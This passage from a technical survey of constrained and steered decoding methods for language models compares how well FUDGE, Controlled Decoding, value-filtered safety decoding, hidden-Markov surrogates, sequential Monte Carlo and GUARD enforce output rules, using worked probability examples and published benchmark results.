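The most direct way to estimate h is to sample several continuations for each candidate token and count how many comply. With 40 candidate tokens and 20 continuations for each, a 200-token reply would take 160,000 continuations. If only one continuation in 1,000 complies (h = 0.001), a sample of 20 will usually contain none that do, and the decoder would wrongly treat the prefix as unable to lead to a compliant output. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) describes the alternative as approximating the probability with a classifier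 or a generative model specialised to the constraint.

### Learning from finished texts

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will have a desired property. Every prefix of a training text gets the same label as the whole text. If three in ten training texts that begin with a given prefix comply, the classifier's best prediction for that prefix is 0.3. If the training texts are samples from the language model, the classifier therefore learns the probability that the model's continuation of a prefix will produce a compliant text.

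During generation, the decoder multiplies the model's probabilities by the classifier's predictions and rescales the results, as in the exact rule. To save time, it considers only the 200 most probable tokens at each step.

Yang and Klein tested this on a whole-output constraint from poetry. A small model was given the first line of a couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet and had to write a second line that had the right metre, rhymed with the first, and ended a sentence. They trained a predictor for each requirement on 10 million texts from the model. With the predictors, the completions met all three requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the original model. Shakespeare's own lines passed the same automatic check 45% of the time. In one couplet, the decoder needed a rhyme for "fear" at the tenth syllable. It could have written "clear" after seven syllables,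 but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" at the tenth.

Yang and Klein state that the method cannot guarantee the property because of the approximate predictions and the 200-token limit. Combining predictors adds another source of error, because multiplying their predictions is correct only if the requirements are independent given the prefix. Suppose the hospital also requires every reply to state a diagnosis. After N, the continuation probability is 0.3 for the privacy rule and 0.7 for the diagnosis rule. The product is 0.21, but the correct value is 0 because no reply that begins with N can satisfy both rules.

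### From compliance to expected reward

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a "prefix scorer" to predict the expected reward of the finished reply, where the reward can be any score. They train it in one of two ways. The first, the FUDGE approach, uses the final reward of a sampled reply as the target for all its prefixes. The second relies on the expected reward of a prefix being the average of the expected rewards after each possible next token. It trains the scorer to match its own predictions one token later, and the actual reward at the end.

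The decoder then chooses each token with probability proportional to

p(v | x) × exp(λ × V(xv))

where V is the expected reward and λ sets the strength of the steering. This rule is provably optimal for an objective that trades the gain in expected reward at each step against the divergence from the model.

Multiplying by exp(λV) only approximates a strict constraint. If allowed replies have a reward of 1 and forbidden ones 0, V is the continuation probability, and the exact rule multiplies by V itself. With perfect predictions and λ = 1, the hospital's decoder would still write NFD about 20% of the time, and no finite λ would reduce that rate to zero. With λ = 5, the rate would fall to 0.07%, but NFG would appear only 4% of the time, compared with 31% in the exact conditional distribution.

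The same scorer can also choose between longer pieces of text:

1. Draw K continuations of M tokens each from the model.
2. Keep the one with the highest prefix score and discard the others.
3. Repeat from the new prefix until the reply is complete.

This blockwise method holds back only M tokens at a time, so a service can stream the reply, whereas choosing the best of K complete replies delays all output until those replies are finished. The blockwise method can also need fewer candidates. When the reward was reply length, blockwise selection with K = 6 did about as well as choosing the best of 50 complete replies.

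Blockwise selection always keeps one of its candidates, even if all of them are bad. With perfect scores, blocks of one token and K = 5, the hospital's decoder begins with N only if all five candidates are N, and follows NF with D only if all five are D. It therefore writes NFD 0.6⁵ × 0.7⁵ ≈ 1.3% of the time. Five complete random draws all fail equally often, but a system that draws complete replies can then abstain.

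Harmlessness was harder to predict than length. People had compared pairs of finished replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two prefix scorers agreed with their preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train the scorers. Blockwise selection improved the replies substantially, but not as much as picking the best of K complete replies. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise in the training data caused the weaker predictions.

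### Filtering tokens by predicted safety

Steering by multiplication changes the probabilities at nearly every step, so it also alters many replies that would have been fine. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, set out to limit such unnecessary interventions. Their decoder leaves the model's proportions alone except that it removes every token whose predicted probability of a safe reply is below a threshold c:

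q(v | x) is proportional to p(v | x) if V(xv) ≥ c, and is 0 otherwise

This is token masking with a stricter test, which also removes tokens that could lead to an allowed output but probably won't.

In the hospital example, a threshold of 0.5 removes N, whose continuation probability is 0.3. The decoder then writes AFD 70% of the time and AFG 30% of the time. Both are allowed, but so is NFG, which the decoder can no longer write. With a threshold of 0.2, N passes and the filter removes only D after NF. NFG then appears 60% of the time, as with ordinary masking. No threshold gives the correct 31%, because the filter either keeps a token at its full weight or removes it.

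The filter can also remove the most probable allowed output. If the model named the patient 90% of the time, NFG would have probability 0.27 and AFD 0.07, but a threshold of 0.5 would block N.

#### What the theorems guarantee

Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with the true values of V, the filtered model is at least as safe on average as the original. At each step, the filter removes only the tokens with the lowest values, which can't lower the average. They also prove that the probability of a safe ending never falls below c.

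For a yes-or-no rule, their definitions imply the stronger result that, with perfect predictions, every finished reply would be allowed, as long as some first token passed the filter. A finished reply has a value of 1 or 0, so any positive threshold blocks the last token of every forbidden reply. The filter also never reaches a dead end after the first token, because the value of a prefix is an average over its next tokens, at least one of which must have a value at least as high.

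A second theorem limits unnecessary interventions. Let p be the probability that the unmodified model answers a prompt safely. For that prompt, the share of safe replies in which the value ever falls below c is at most

c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

The bound holds because a reply whose value has just fallen below c has a probability of less than c of ending safely. Among replies that fall below the threshold, the safe ones therefore have at most c/(1 − c) times the total probability of the unsafe ones, and all unsafe replies together have probability 1 − p. In the hospital example, a threshold of 0.5 gives a bound of 72%, while the actual share is 31%, since NFG accounts for 0.18 of the safe replies' total probability of 0.58. For a threshold just above 0.3, the bound is also 31%, so the bound can be tight.

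#### The probe and its calibration

In practice, V comes from a probe, a small neural network that reads the language model's hidden states (its internal representations of the text so far). Einbinder and colleagues trained the probe on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled replies each. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. On a sample of 280, its labels matched the researchers' 91.4% of the time.

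The theorems above do not cover a probe that makes mistakes. To restore the limit on unnecessary interventions, the developer sets the threshold from data:

1. Generate replies with the unmodified model and keep n safe ones.
2. Record the lowest score that the probe gives at any point in each reply.
3. Choose a maximum rate α of unnecessary interventions.
4. Use the highest threshold for which at most (n + 1) × α − 1 of the lowest scores, rounded down, fall below it.

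With 99 safe replies and α = 0.05, at most four may fall below the threshold. The probability that the filter disturbs a new safe reply is then at most α, provided that new safe replies are exchangeable with those used to set the threshold. This guarantee holds however bad the probe is, but it doesn't limit how many unsafe replies get through, so a useless probe could satisfy it without preventing any violations.

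The decoder draws one token and keeps it if it passes. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest score. This fallback lets generation continue but accepts a token that fails the threshold, so under a strict rule the system should abstain instead.

#### Results

The table gives results for prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The unmodified model's replies were harmless 84% of the time.

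| Maximum rate of unnecessary interventions (α) | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to the original reply | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% |

A limit of 5% left most replies unchanged but did not measurably improve safety. The clearest gains came at settings that allow the filter to disturb up to about half of all safe replies. The helpfulness score counts a refusal as unhelpful even when the request is harmful, so part of its decline comes from refusals that a safety filter should cause. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the probe's training data and judged the final replies, so any labelling mistakes could recur unnoticed in the evaluation.

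The filter sometimes made a safe reply unsafe. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the unmodified model declined and suggested learning about their history, while the filtered model went on to describe what they contain.

The probe was much better at ranking prefixes than at estimating probabilities. It scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on a standard measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its probability estimates differed from the observed rates by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. The exact rule would carry these errors into the token probabilities. A threshold depends mainly on the ranking, and is affected only by errors that move a token across it. Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with Controlled Decoding in 15 tests, 12 of them with random noise added to the probe's scores, and the filter produced more harmless replies in 14.

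### Exact calculation in a simpler model

If the rule is an automaton, a developer can also predict compliance by fitting a simpler model to the language model and calculating the exact probability, under the simpler model, that the continuation will comply. A hidden Markov model suits this purpose because it summarises the past in one hidden state.

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, introduced this approach as GeLaTo. They drew texts from GPT-2 Large and trained a hidden Markov model with 4,096 hidden states to imitate them. The decoder then uses

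q(v | x) is proportional to p(v | x) × h_HMM(xv)

where p comes from the language model and h_HMM from the hidden Markov model, called the surrogate. The language model provides the fluency, and the surrogate indicates which tokens make compliance likely.

GeLaTo handles rules that require certain words. Its dynamic programme records which of the words are still missing, so the work doubles with each additional word. A 2024 successor, Ctrl-G, works with any deterministic automaton. As *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) explains, the program calculates backwards the probability of compliance for every pair of a hidden state z and an automaton state s:

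g_t(z, s) = sum over hidden states z′ and tokens v of P(z′ | z) × P(v | z′) × g_{t+1}(z′, s′)

Here s′ is the state the automaton moves to from s after reading v. At the maximum length, g is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The prefix determines the automaton state but not the hidden state, so the program averages g over the hidden states, weighting each by its probability given the prefix.

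The surrogate does not depend on the rule, so a developer can train it once and use it with many automata, whereas FUDGE requires training a classifier for each new kind of rule.

On CommonGen, where each sentence must use several given words, every GeLaTo output used all of them. The best earlier method that had not trained on the task included 97.1% of the required words and scored slightly lower on text quality, with a BLEU of 28.6 compared with GeLaTo's 29.0. GeLaTo took between 14 and 143 seconds per example, depending on the settings and number of words, while the earlier method took about 8 to 10 minutes.

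#### Why a poor surrogate can still give valid output

Suppose the surrogate predicts that a diagnosis follows the patient's name 50% of the time instead of 70%. The decoder then uses 0.5 for N and chooses it 43% of the time instead of 31%, so it writes NFG too often. But after NF, the automaton shows that D would complete a forbidden reply, so D's continuation probability is exactly 0 with any surrogate and the decoder never writes NFD.

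Sun and Meel prove this property for their method, which estimates the surrogate's continuation probabilities by random sampling. The automaton accepts every returned sequence, however inaccurate the estimates are, because the last step uses the automaton's result instead of an estimate. The proof requires at least one token to have a positive weight at every step, but a positive estimate for a dead prefix could lead the decoder to a point where every token has weight zero.

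Errors in the surrogate do affect the quality of the text. When Zhang and colleagues generated text with versions of the surrogate from different stages of training, the versions that imitated GPT-2 more closely produced better sentences.

#### Proposals that look ahead to the token limit

Dang and colleagues build on GeLaTo in two steps. Globally constrained decoding, the first, uses only the automaton. It is masking that takes the token limit into account, as described earlier, calculated with matrices on a graphics processor. The second step, the probabilistic version, adds a hidden Markov model. It chooses tokens with probability proportional to

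p(v | x)^w × p_HMM(v | x, allowed)^(1−w)

where w, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the language model gets.

Like Dang and Ermon's method for diffusion models, this one accepts nondeterministic automata. For a grammar of database queries, the nondeterministic automaton had about 32,000 states, while the computer ran out of memory building the deterministic one. The drawback, as in their method, is that texts with several accepting paths get extra weight, so p_HMM is no longer exactly the surrogate's conditional distribution.

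Dang and colleagues use both versions as proposals for sequential Monte Carlo, a weighted sampling method that develops several candidates in parallel and corrects their proportions. In a test of JSON function calls limited to 128 tokens, ordinary masking with 16 candidates produced valid output 95.4% of the time, while both new proposals always did. The share of calls that were also correct was 69.7% with ordinary masking and 71.6% with the largest surrogate.

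The results for database queries indicate how much the surrogate relies on this correction.

| Proposal | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Globally constrained decoding | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| With a hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With a single candidate, nothing corrects the surrogate's errors, and adding the surrogate lowered accuracy. With eight candidates, the combination was barely better than the automaton alone. Globally constrained decoding took 1.1 times as long as unconstrained generation, while the version with a surrogate took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long, depending on the number of hidden states.

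### Estimating compliance from a classifier's gradient

An automaton cannot represent toxicity or tone. For such properties, Ahmed and colleagues developed SConE, which uses an existing classifier of finished texts and requires no further training. For each of the most probable next tokens, it works as follows:

1. A small auxiliary model fills in one plausible continuation.
2. For every position in this continuation, the auxiliary model gives the probabilities of alternative words, assuming that the other words stay the same.
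3. The classifier scores the continuation and calculates its gradient, which indicates how the score would change if the words changed slightly.
4. The program combines the gradient with the probabilities of the alternative words to estimate the average score of all similar continuations.

In symbols, if s is the sampled continuation, φ(s) its score and e(s) the average of the numerical vectors that represent its words, the estimate is

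φ(s) + ∇φ(s) · (average of e over similar continuations − e(s))

The program then uses these estimates to adjust the next-token probabilities. The exact rule would multiply each probability by its estimate, but the published pseudocode first passes the estimates through a softmax, so it multiplies by the exponential of the estimate, as Controlled Decoding does.

A straight-line approximation works best when the score changes smoothly. For a strict rule, the score may be flat around the sample, in which case the estimate only shows whether that one continuation complies. In the hospital example, the estimate for N would be 1 when the sampled continuation ends in a general remark (30% of the time) and 0 when it ends in a diagnosis. These estimates correctly average 0.3, but the exact rule would turn them into a probability for N of 0.6 or 0, so the decoder would choose N 18% of the time instead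 of 31%.

Ahmed and colleagues tested SConE on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model using 400 prompts, half of them toxic. They generated ten continuations of up to 25 tokens for each prompt.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | The same, for toxic prompts only | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 37.25% | 64.5% | 12.2 |
| Beam search | 17.25% | 31.5% | 8.0 |
| Best of N complete samples | 2.75% | 4.5% | 15.5 |
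| SConE | 0.25% | 0% | 14.9 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model. Lower is usually better, although beam search's perplexity is low because its text is repetitive. The same classifier steered the model and measured toxicity, so the results show how well SConE controls that classifier's scores, which may include mistakes. The method works equally well for increasing toxicity. When Ahmed and colleagues used it that way, 93.75% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 62.5% for best-of-N sampling.

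### What fails when the prediction is wrong

Small errors in estimating h can accumulate over many tokens. If every estimate is within 1% of its true value, the exact rule gives each token a probability within about 2% of the correct one. Over 200 tokens, the probability of a complete output can then be wrong by a factor of up to about 55. Depending on the method, such errors either change only the relative probabilities of the permitted outputs or also allow forbidden ones.

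| Method | With perfect predictions | With wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Exact conditional distribution, if it considers every token | Wrong proportions and some forbidden replies |
| Controlled Decoding by token | Wrong proportions and some forbidden replies | Possibly more forbidden replies |
| Controlled Decoding by block | A forbidden reply when every candidate is bad | Good blocks lose to bad ones |
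| Value-filtered decoding | Only allowed replies if a passing token is always found, but some allowed replies are lost | Some forbidden replies, although the limit on unnecessary interventions still holds |
| Hidden Markov model with an automaton | Exact conditional distribution, if the automaton is deterministic and the language model has full weight | Wrong proportions and poorer text, but no violation of the automaton |
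| SConE, applying the exact rule | Exact conditional distribution, if it considers every token | Wrong proportions and some forbidden replies |

The hidden Markov methods can guarantee compliance because the automaton checks a finished text against its rule without error. A learned predictor can handle harms that no automaton describes, but its predictions can be wrong even at the last token.

With any of these methods, a system can also check the finished reply and draw again if it fails. If steering raises the share of allowed replies from 1% to 50%, the average number of draws falls from 100 to two. If the checker is correct, no forbidden reply reaches the user. But the accepted replies keep the relative proportions the steered decoder gave them, so if a predictor has made NFG too likely compared with AFD, discarding forbidden replies doesn't correct that.

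## Correcting the distribution with weighted sampling

A program can correct the proportions that a masked or steered decoder gets wrong if it can compute each reply's probability under both the decoder and the original model. It generates several replies, weights each to correct for the difference between the two probabilities, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. With enough replies, the distribution of the chosen replies comes as close as desired to the exact conditional distribution.

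### Importance weighting

Importance sampling draws from a distribution that is easy to sample, called the proposal q, and gives each output y the weight

w(y) = p(y) / q(y) if y is allowed, and 0 otherwise

The program then returns one of its N draws, chosen with probability proportional to weight. Weights are low for outputs that the proposal produces too often and high for those it produces too rarely.

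Masking is a convenient proposal distribution because the decoder already computes each value of m when it rescales the token probabilities. An output's probability under masking is its probability under the model divided by the product of the values of m along its path, so its weight is that product. In the hospital example, the weight is 0.3 for the path through N and 1 for the paths through A.

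| Reply | Probability with masking | Weight | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFD | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.483 |
| NFG | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.310 |
| AFG | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.207 |

The last column is the exact conditional distribution. The products add up to 0.58, the allowed mass, so the average weight of the draws is also an unbiased estimate of Z.

A finite number of draws only approximates these proportions. With one draw, the weight has no effect, and the program returns NFG 60% of the time, as masking alone does. This falls to 47% with two draws and 34% with ten, while the correct figure is 31%. Because the mask is perfect, every reply is allowed for any number of draws.

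Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the number of draws needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the proposal. In the hospital example, this divergence is 0.17. If a long reply contained 50 independent choices of the same kind, the divergence would be about 8.6, which suggests that thousands of draws would be needed.

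### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling applies its weights only to finished replies, so it can spend most of its computation on replies that end up with almost no weight. Sequential Monte Carlo applies them while the text is still growing. It develops N partial outputs, called particles, side by side, drops those with low weights and copies those with high ones. Loula and colleagues use this procedure:

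1. Start with N copies of the empty prefix, each with weight 1.
2. Extend every unfinished particle by one token, using masking for the rules that are cheap to check.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by m, the total probability of the tokens the mask permitted, and by the ratio of its new score to its old one under any slower check.
4. Draw N particles from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and give them all equal weights.
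5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every particle is complete, then return one in proportion to its weight.

The slower check scores a complete output 1 if it is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden. Its score for an unfinished prefix is a guess about whether the prefix will lead to an allowed output. Each new score is divided by the previous one when the weight is updated, so the guesses cancel out by the end. If a path scores 0.5, then 0.8, then 1, its weight is multiplied by 0.5, 1.6 and 1.25, which comes to 1. A poor guess therefore wastes computation but does not change the distribution that the method approaches as N grows.

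A score of zero permanently removes the particle. Loula and colleagues require that once a prefix scores zero, all its extensions do too. If every claim must be followed by a source, a prefix with an unsourced claim therefore needs a positive score, because the source may still come later.

In practice, the program resamples only when the weights have become very uneven. It measures this by the effective sample size,

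(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Six particles with weight 0.3 and four with weight 1 have an effective sample size of 7.4. Loula and colleagues give a third of N as a typical threshold for resampling.

#### When the verdict comes late

Resampling helps only if something distinguishes good prefixes from bad ones before the output is complete. In the hospital example, m is 1 for every particle at the first two steps, so the weights remain equal until the last token. Sequential Monte Carlo therefore does no better than importance sampling.

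Suppose instead that only a check on the finished text can identify violations and that the allowed mass is 0.01. With ten particles drawn from the model, there is a 90% chance that none passes the final check, in which case the system has to abstain. There is a 9% chance that exactly one passes, and resampling then turns it into ten copies of the same reply. Dang and colleagues note that a token limit can also make the finished output invalid, even with masking.

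A misleading early score is also a risk when N is small. If the score for AF were far too low, resampling might drop every particle that began with A before the final check could raise their weights again.

### Which parts of the method help

Loula and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, with ten particles in the main experiments:

- **Goal inference:** the model states the goal of a block-stacking plan in a formal language. The slower check simulates the plan.
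- **Molecules:** the model writes the formula of a drug-like molecule. The slower check validates partial formulas.
- **Data science:** the model writes Python code. The slower check runs the unfinished program on a test case and looks for errors.
- **Database queries:** the model translates questions into SQL. The slower check looks for columns that do not belong to the tables in the query.

The data science experiments used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the rest used models with 8 billion. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy, except for molecules, where they measure drug-likeness. The table has gaps because the data science task used no grammar.

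| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Masking with a grammar | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Masking and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Masking, weights and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Masking and slower check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Masking, weights and slower check | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
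| All four | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Correcting the weights made a clear difference for database queries but little or none for the other tasks. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort the output distribution less on these formal tasks than on ordinary prose. Resampling mattered most for goal inference and molecules, and had no effect on database queries. The researchers also estimated how far each method's output distribution was from the target on one representative problem per task. Methods without weight correction were significantly further away on all four.

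Using more particles improved scores on tasks where the slower check was informative. In goal inference, the full method scored 0.319 with 5 particles, 0.419 with 10 and 0.611 with 50. Importance sampling with the same checks scored only 0.393 with 50. For molecules and database queries, the number of particles hardly mattered.

Loula and colleagues describe the extra overhead as minimal. The slower check took from 0.3 milliseconds per token for molecules to 31 milliseconds per token for database queries. The database figure is higher than the 7 to 15 milliseconds that Asadulaev measured for a complete run of a model, although the two tests used different models and hardware.

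Sequential Monte Carlo does not always improve on simpler methods. *GrammarRL* uses reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter model for decoding under a grammar, and compares it with the same sampling methods run with ten particles. On the Gloss task, the trained model scored about 0.55 with a single greedy pass. Greedy decoding without this training scored 0.339, and the full sequential Monte Carlo method scored 0.236.

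### Estimating the weights without checking every token

The weights require m, and computing m exactly means checking every token in the vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000. This is impractical if the check is an arbitrary program. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* avoids it by extending lazy checking, which tests only the tokens the decoder draws:

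1. Draw tokens from the model, removing each one that fails, until one passes. This is the next token.
2. Add up the original probabilities of the tokens removed so far, and call the sum ψ.
3. Continue drawing in the same way until a token passes again. It may be the same one.
4. If n tokens failed in total, estimate m as (1 − ψ) / (n + 1).

The estimate is provably correct on average. After NF in the hospital example, m is 0.3 and only G passes. There are three cases:

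| Draws | Probability | Estimate of m |
|---|---|---|
| G, then G | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 1 |
| G, then D, then G | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.5 |
| D, then G, then G | 0.7 | 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 |

The average is 0.09 + 0.105 + 0.105 = 0.3. With unbiased estimates, sequential Monte Carlo still approaches the correct distribution as the number of particles grows.

In most steps, the program has to check only two or three tokens. On a pattern-matching task, generating a string took 0.13 seconds when the decoder tested only the tokens it drew, compared with 6.91 seconds with a full mask. Accuracy was about the same.

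Five particles with weights and resampling produced valid JSON documents 90.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% for masking alone and 84.5% for filtering ten complete draws from the model. For database queries, the gain over filtering was within the margin of error (60.8% versus 60.0%), and generation took almost twice as long.

### Applications in 2026

*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language tutoring. The tutor's reply must contain a construction the student is practising, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". An unfinished reply that lacks the construction may still include it later, so the program uses two checks. A quick text search scores unfinished replies higher once "enjoy" appears, and a grammatical analysis checks that the finished reply contains the full construction.

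With these checks, a model with 0.5 billion parameters used the required construction 98% of the time, up from 58%. The best earlier result was 96.3%, from a model 140 times larger that used prompting and an extra validation step. A language model judged the new results, and a second one agreed with it 94.5% of the time. McCurdy and colleagues always return the particle with the highest weight, which suits tutoring but means the outputs are not samples from the exact conditional distribution. They also had larger models write the checking programs, to avoid writing every check by hand, and extended the method to hundreds of constructions.

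Other work changes the target distribution instead of the rule. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses weighted particles to steer a model towards higher rewards without further training, and *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses weighted particles to sample from a combination of models.

### Going back after an error

A decoder can also correct the proportions by using its earlier samples. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, ASAp, in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. ASAp keeps an estimate of the continuation probability of each prefix it has visited. The estimates start too high and fall as the decoder finds outputs that break the rule. In their tests on code generation and language-processing tasks, ASAp's outputs were often more probable under the model than those of ordinary masking.

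*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) describes ASAp as sampling without replacement. The decoder removes each error it finds from the distribution and restarts the reply. Like adaptive rejection sampling, this is exact but slow when there are many different errors. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* cites experiments in which ASAp needed thousands of samples to start converging.

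Melcer and colleagues propose going back only part of the way. Their method, Approximately Aligned Decoding, also removes the error from the distribution, but then tries to keep the beginning of the text:

1. Go through the text from the first token.
2. Keep each token with probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one, or always if its probability has risen.
3. At the first token that fails this test, draw a replacement from the tokens whose probability has risen, in proportion to the increase.
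4. Continue generating from there.

If the hospital's decoder writes NFD, it removes that reply, which lowers the probability of N from 0.6 to 0.310. With probability 0.310 / 0.6 ≈ 0.52, the decoder keeps N and replaces D with G. Otherwise, it switches to A and writes a new ending. It returns NFG 40% of the time, compared with 60% under masking and 31% under the correct distribution. Some distortion remains because the decoder adjusts its choices only when it encounters an error.

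Melcer and colleagues asked a model with 7 billion parameters to write texts without a particular vowel, using 25 prompts. Human raters scored the texts' quality.

| Method | Quality (1 to 5) | Respects the intent of the rule (1 to 3) | Model runs per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |
| Approximately Aligned Decoding | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |

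Masking often produced misspelled words or replaced the forbidden letter with a Cyrillic one that looks like it. ASAp usually reached the limit of 2,000 model runs after a few words. When errors were rarer, the two backtracking methods performed alike. In a test that blocked references to nonexistent functions in Python code, both solved about 26% of the programming tasks on which the methods differed, compared with 22% for masking. ASAp needed 1.56 model runs per token, while the new method needed 1.08.

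Both methods assume that no continuation can repair an error. For other rules, such as a required closing warning, they can check only the complete reply.

### Training a better proposal

These methods all use extra computation on each reply. GUARD, a method by Kim and colleagues, moves much of it to training. It trains a language model to imitate the exact conditional distribution, then samples replies from the trained model until one passes the checker.

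Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, training alone cannot always produce the target distribution. For some efficient autoregressive model and efficient checker, no efficient autoregressive model exactly matches the original model's distribution conditioned on the checker accepting the output. The proof adapts Lin and colleagues' argument about strings in which a formula is followed by its solution, using a checker that accepts only correct solutions.

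Rejection sampling with a correct checker then enforces the rule but, as with a steered decoder, keeps the trained model's errors in the proportions. A second theorem connects these errors with the acceptance rate. Let g be the exact conditional distribution, a′ the proposal and g′ the distribution of its accepted replies. Then

D(g ‖ a′) = D(g ‖ g′) − log(acceptance rate of a′)

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Neither term on the right can be negative, so a proposal close to the target both passes often and gives nearly the right proportions. The table applies the formula to three proposals for the hospital. The trained proposal is an invented one that names the patient 35% of the time and adds a diagnosis to 10% of those replies.

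| Proposal | Acceptance rate | −log(acceptance rate) | Distortion, D(g ‖ g′) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 58% | 0.5447 | 0 | 0.5447 |
| Masking | 100% | 0 | 0.1711 | 0.1711 |
| A trained model | 96.5% | 0.0356 | 0.0006 | 0.0362 |

In one experiment, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens that included the word "amazing". The original model did so once in about 435 attempts. After training on 800,000 samples, the proposal succeeded once in 2.4 attempts, with little distortion. Counting only the samples drawn, training the proposal would take fewer samples than using the original model after about 1,850 replies. In another experiment, a story with a sad opening had to end happily, and training raised the acceptance rate from 0.5% to 30.6%.

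Asking the model to use the word "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate, but it made the accepted texts more alike and moved the word towards the beginning. Kim and colleagues got the best results by starting with the prompted model and training it. They repeatedly sampled from the current proposal and adjusted it towards the target, so each improvement gave them more accepted samples to learn from.

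### Conditioning a simpler distribution around a sample

Locally constrained resampling, which Ahmed and colleagues introduced in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, begins with a complete reply and repairs it:

1. Draw a reply ỹ from the model, without any constraint.
2. For each position, calculate the probability of every possible token there, keeping the rest of ỹ fixed.
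3. Treat the positions as independent, and condition the resulting simple distribution on the rule.
4. Draw a reply y from this conditioned distribution.
5. Give y a weight that corrects for the approximation, and after repeating the process several times, choose one of the results in proportion to weight.

If p_ỹ is the simple distribution around ỹ, the weight is

w = p(y) × p_y(ỹ) / (p(ỹ) × p_ỹ(y | allowed))

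Conditioning is tractable because the positions no longer depend on each other, as in a single step of a diffusion model. Ahmed and colleagues represent the rule as a logical circuit, which can be exponentially smaller than an automaton for the same rule. Every reply is guaranteed to obey the rule, but the proportions become exact only as the number of samples grows. In the hospital example, the model's choices really are independent, so every weight is 0.58 and even a single sample comes from the exact distribution.

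Calculating the alternatives takes a lot of compute. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a 20-token reply has about 200,000 variants that differ in one token, and the published algorithm runs all of them through the model.

A toxicity test used a list of banned words as the constraint. With Llama 3 8B and toxic prompts, masking reduced the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 38.3% to 32.4%, and locally constrained resampling reduced it to 28.0%. Fluency was the same for both. The additional reduction is plausible because masking only replaces the banned word, whereas the weights also favour sentences in which a banned word was unlikely. Most of the toxicity remained because much of it doesn't depend on listed words.

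The same model solved every Sudoku in a test set with ten empty cells per puzzle, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, without constraints, solved fewer than half. This shows that the circuit can enforce the rules of Sudoku. It shows little about the sampling, because a proper Sudoku has only one solution, so the constraint determines the answer regardless of the model's probabilities.

### Validity, distortion and cost

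The last column of the table gives each method's probability of NFG in the hospital example, where the correct value is 31%. The figures are based on ten draws or particles for the first three methods, one sample for locally constrained resampling, and the invented proposal for GUARD.

| Method | Forbidden replies | Proportions | Model runs | NFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting of masked replies | None with a perfect mask | Exact as N grows | N replies | 34% |
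| Sequential Monte Carlo | None, but may have to abstain | Exact as N grows | N replies | 34% |
| The same, with adaptive weighted rejection sampling | None, but may have to abstain | Exact as N grows | N replies, with far fewer token checks | 33% |
| ASAp with restarts | None | Exact | A new start after every error | 31% |
| Approximately Aligned Decoding | None | Between masking and exact | Part of the reply again after every error | 40% |
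| GUARD | None | As good as the trained proposal | Training, then 1 / acceptance rate replies | 33% |
| Locally constrained resampling | None | Exact as N grows | N replies and all their one-token variants | 31% |

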